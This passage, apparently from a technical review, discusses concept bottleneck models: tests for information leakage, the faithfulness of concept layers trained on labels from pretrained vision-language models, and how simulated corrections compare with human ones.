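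Skirzyński and colleagues separated these causes by "correcting" a model with its own answers. They rounded each predicted concept to present or absent and supplied the result as if a person had given it. This doesn't change the model's answer for any concept, so any loss of accuracy must come from information the replacement erased. For a label-free bottleneck trained on CLIP's labels for the robots, replacing predictions with the model's own answers lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on the robots selected for correction. Using the true labels lowered it by 14.7 points, so most of the harm came from the replacement. A plain bottleneck trained on the first concept set lost no accuracy when given its own answers and gained 25.4 points when given the true labels.

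Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the losses to leakage, but rounding also discards uncertainty about the concept. A probability of 0.6 may reflect only that uncertainty, and rounding it to 1 can make the prediction worse even when no information has leaked.

The difference between human and machine labels also appeared in photographs. On 25 CUB species, a label-free bottleneck was initially more accurate than one trained on human annotations, at 84.8% compared with 39.6%. Correcting every concept lowered the label-free model's accuracy to 44.5% and raised the other model's to 70.6%. These figures come from one training run.

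### Faithfulness of bottlenecks fitted to pretrained models

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) examine whether a concept layer added to a trained network predicts the intended concepts on images from the actual task. They call such a layer faithful if it minimises the expected concept error on those images. Whether a layer is faithful does not determine whether it leaks.

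They first replaced the concept layer with random projections, which are random weighted sums of the network's outputs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of projections, and bottlenecks with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size. If the network's outputs vary in only $m$ independent directions, a classifier can reconstruct those outputs from about $m$ random projections.

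Schmalwasser and colleagues ran their main test on drawings of objects whose shape, colour and texture were known. They compared two label predictors that received the same predicted concepts. One learned from those concepts, and the other was a fixed rule that gives the correct class when the concepts are correct. Some of the concept layers learned from CLIP, Grounding DINO or DINOv3, which can all match images with text.

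| Training data for the concept layer | Concept accuracy | Learned predictor | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated patterns, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

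The learned predictor compensated for bad concepts in every case. Under the fixed rule, the Grounding DINO version barely beat the 3% accuracy of guessing, even though 85% of its concept predictions were correct. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one drawing, so a model can be right about most of them and still miss those that identify the object.

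Random label errors did little damage because they cancel out over many images, unlike systematic errors, such as when a labelling model marks a boat wherever there is water. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between the label errors and the pretrained network's outputs. Grounding DINO's labels had the smallest average correlation, at 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP's and 0.155 for DINOv3's, so they prefer Grounding DINO on this criterion. The fixed rule ranks the three models in the opposite order, which suggests that such small differences in average correlation are a poor basis for choosing a labelling model.

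Their other measure applies to concept layers trained on a separate dataset and needs no concept labels for the task. A classifier learns to distinguish that dataset's images from the task's images using the pretrained network's outputs. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated divergence is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 2 when the classifier never confuses them. The divergence correlated at more than 0.9 with the concept layer's error on the new images across pairs of datasets of drawings. A high divergence can indicate that a concept layer may transfer badly, but the measure doesn't detect leakage or wrong labels.

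### Corrections by people

In the correction experiments of Skirzyński and colleagues and of Park, the answers came from recorded labels, a simulated user or a language model. The robots in the benchmark come from a psychology study of how explanations help people discover categories, so it would suit human participants, but the published results include none. The naming test by Madsen and colleagues did involve people, but it tested whether concept names fitted lists of words, and the participants did not correct any predictions.

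Simulated users can mislead because the kind of mistake matters as much as the number. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert, who was right 80% of the time on every robot concept, with a language model that was right about 80% of the time overall. The expert's corrections gave a plain bottleneck model 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections, while the language model's gave 11%. The language model did no better than guessing on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Swapping only their answers about knees reversed the results. Human mistakes probably also cluster on features that are hard to see.

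Park simulated mistakes by reversing each answer with a probability of 10% or 20%. A latent class model given this rate can weigh each answer against the others, so an answer that conflicts with the rest changes the class weights only slightly. With 20% of answers wrong on CUB, this model's accuracy averaged 93.7% over the stages of correction, compared with at most 84.0% for the other designs. But the reversals were independent, and the model was given their rate. Experts who consistently misjudge the same feature would not make independent errors, and a hospital would have to measure its own radiologists' error rates to provide them to the model.
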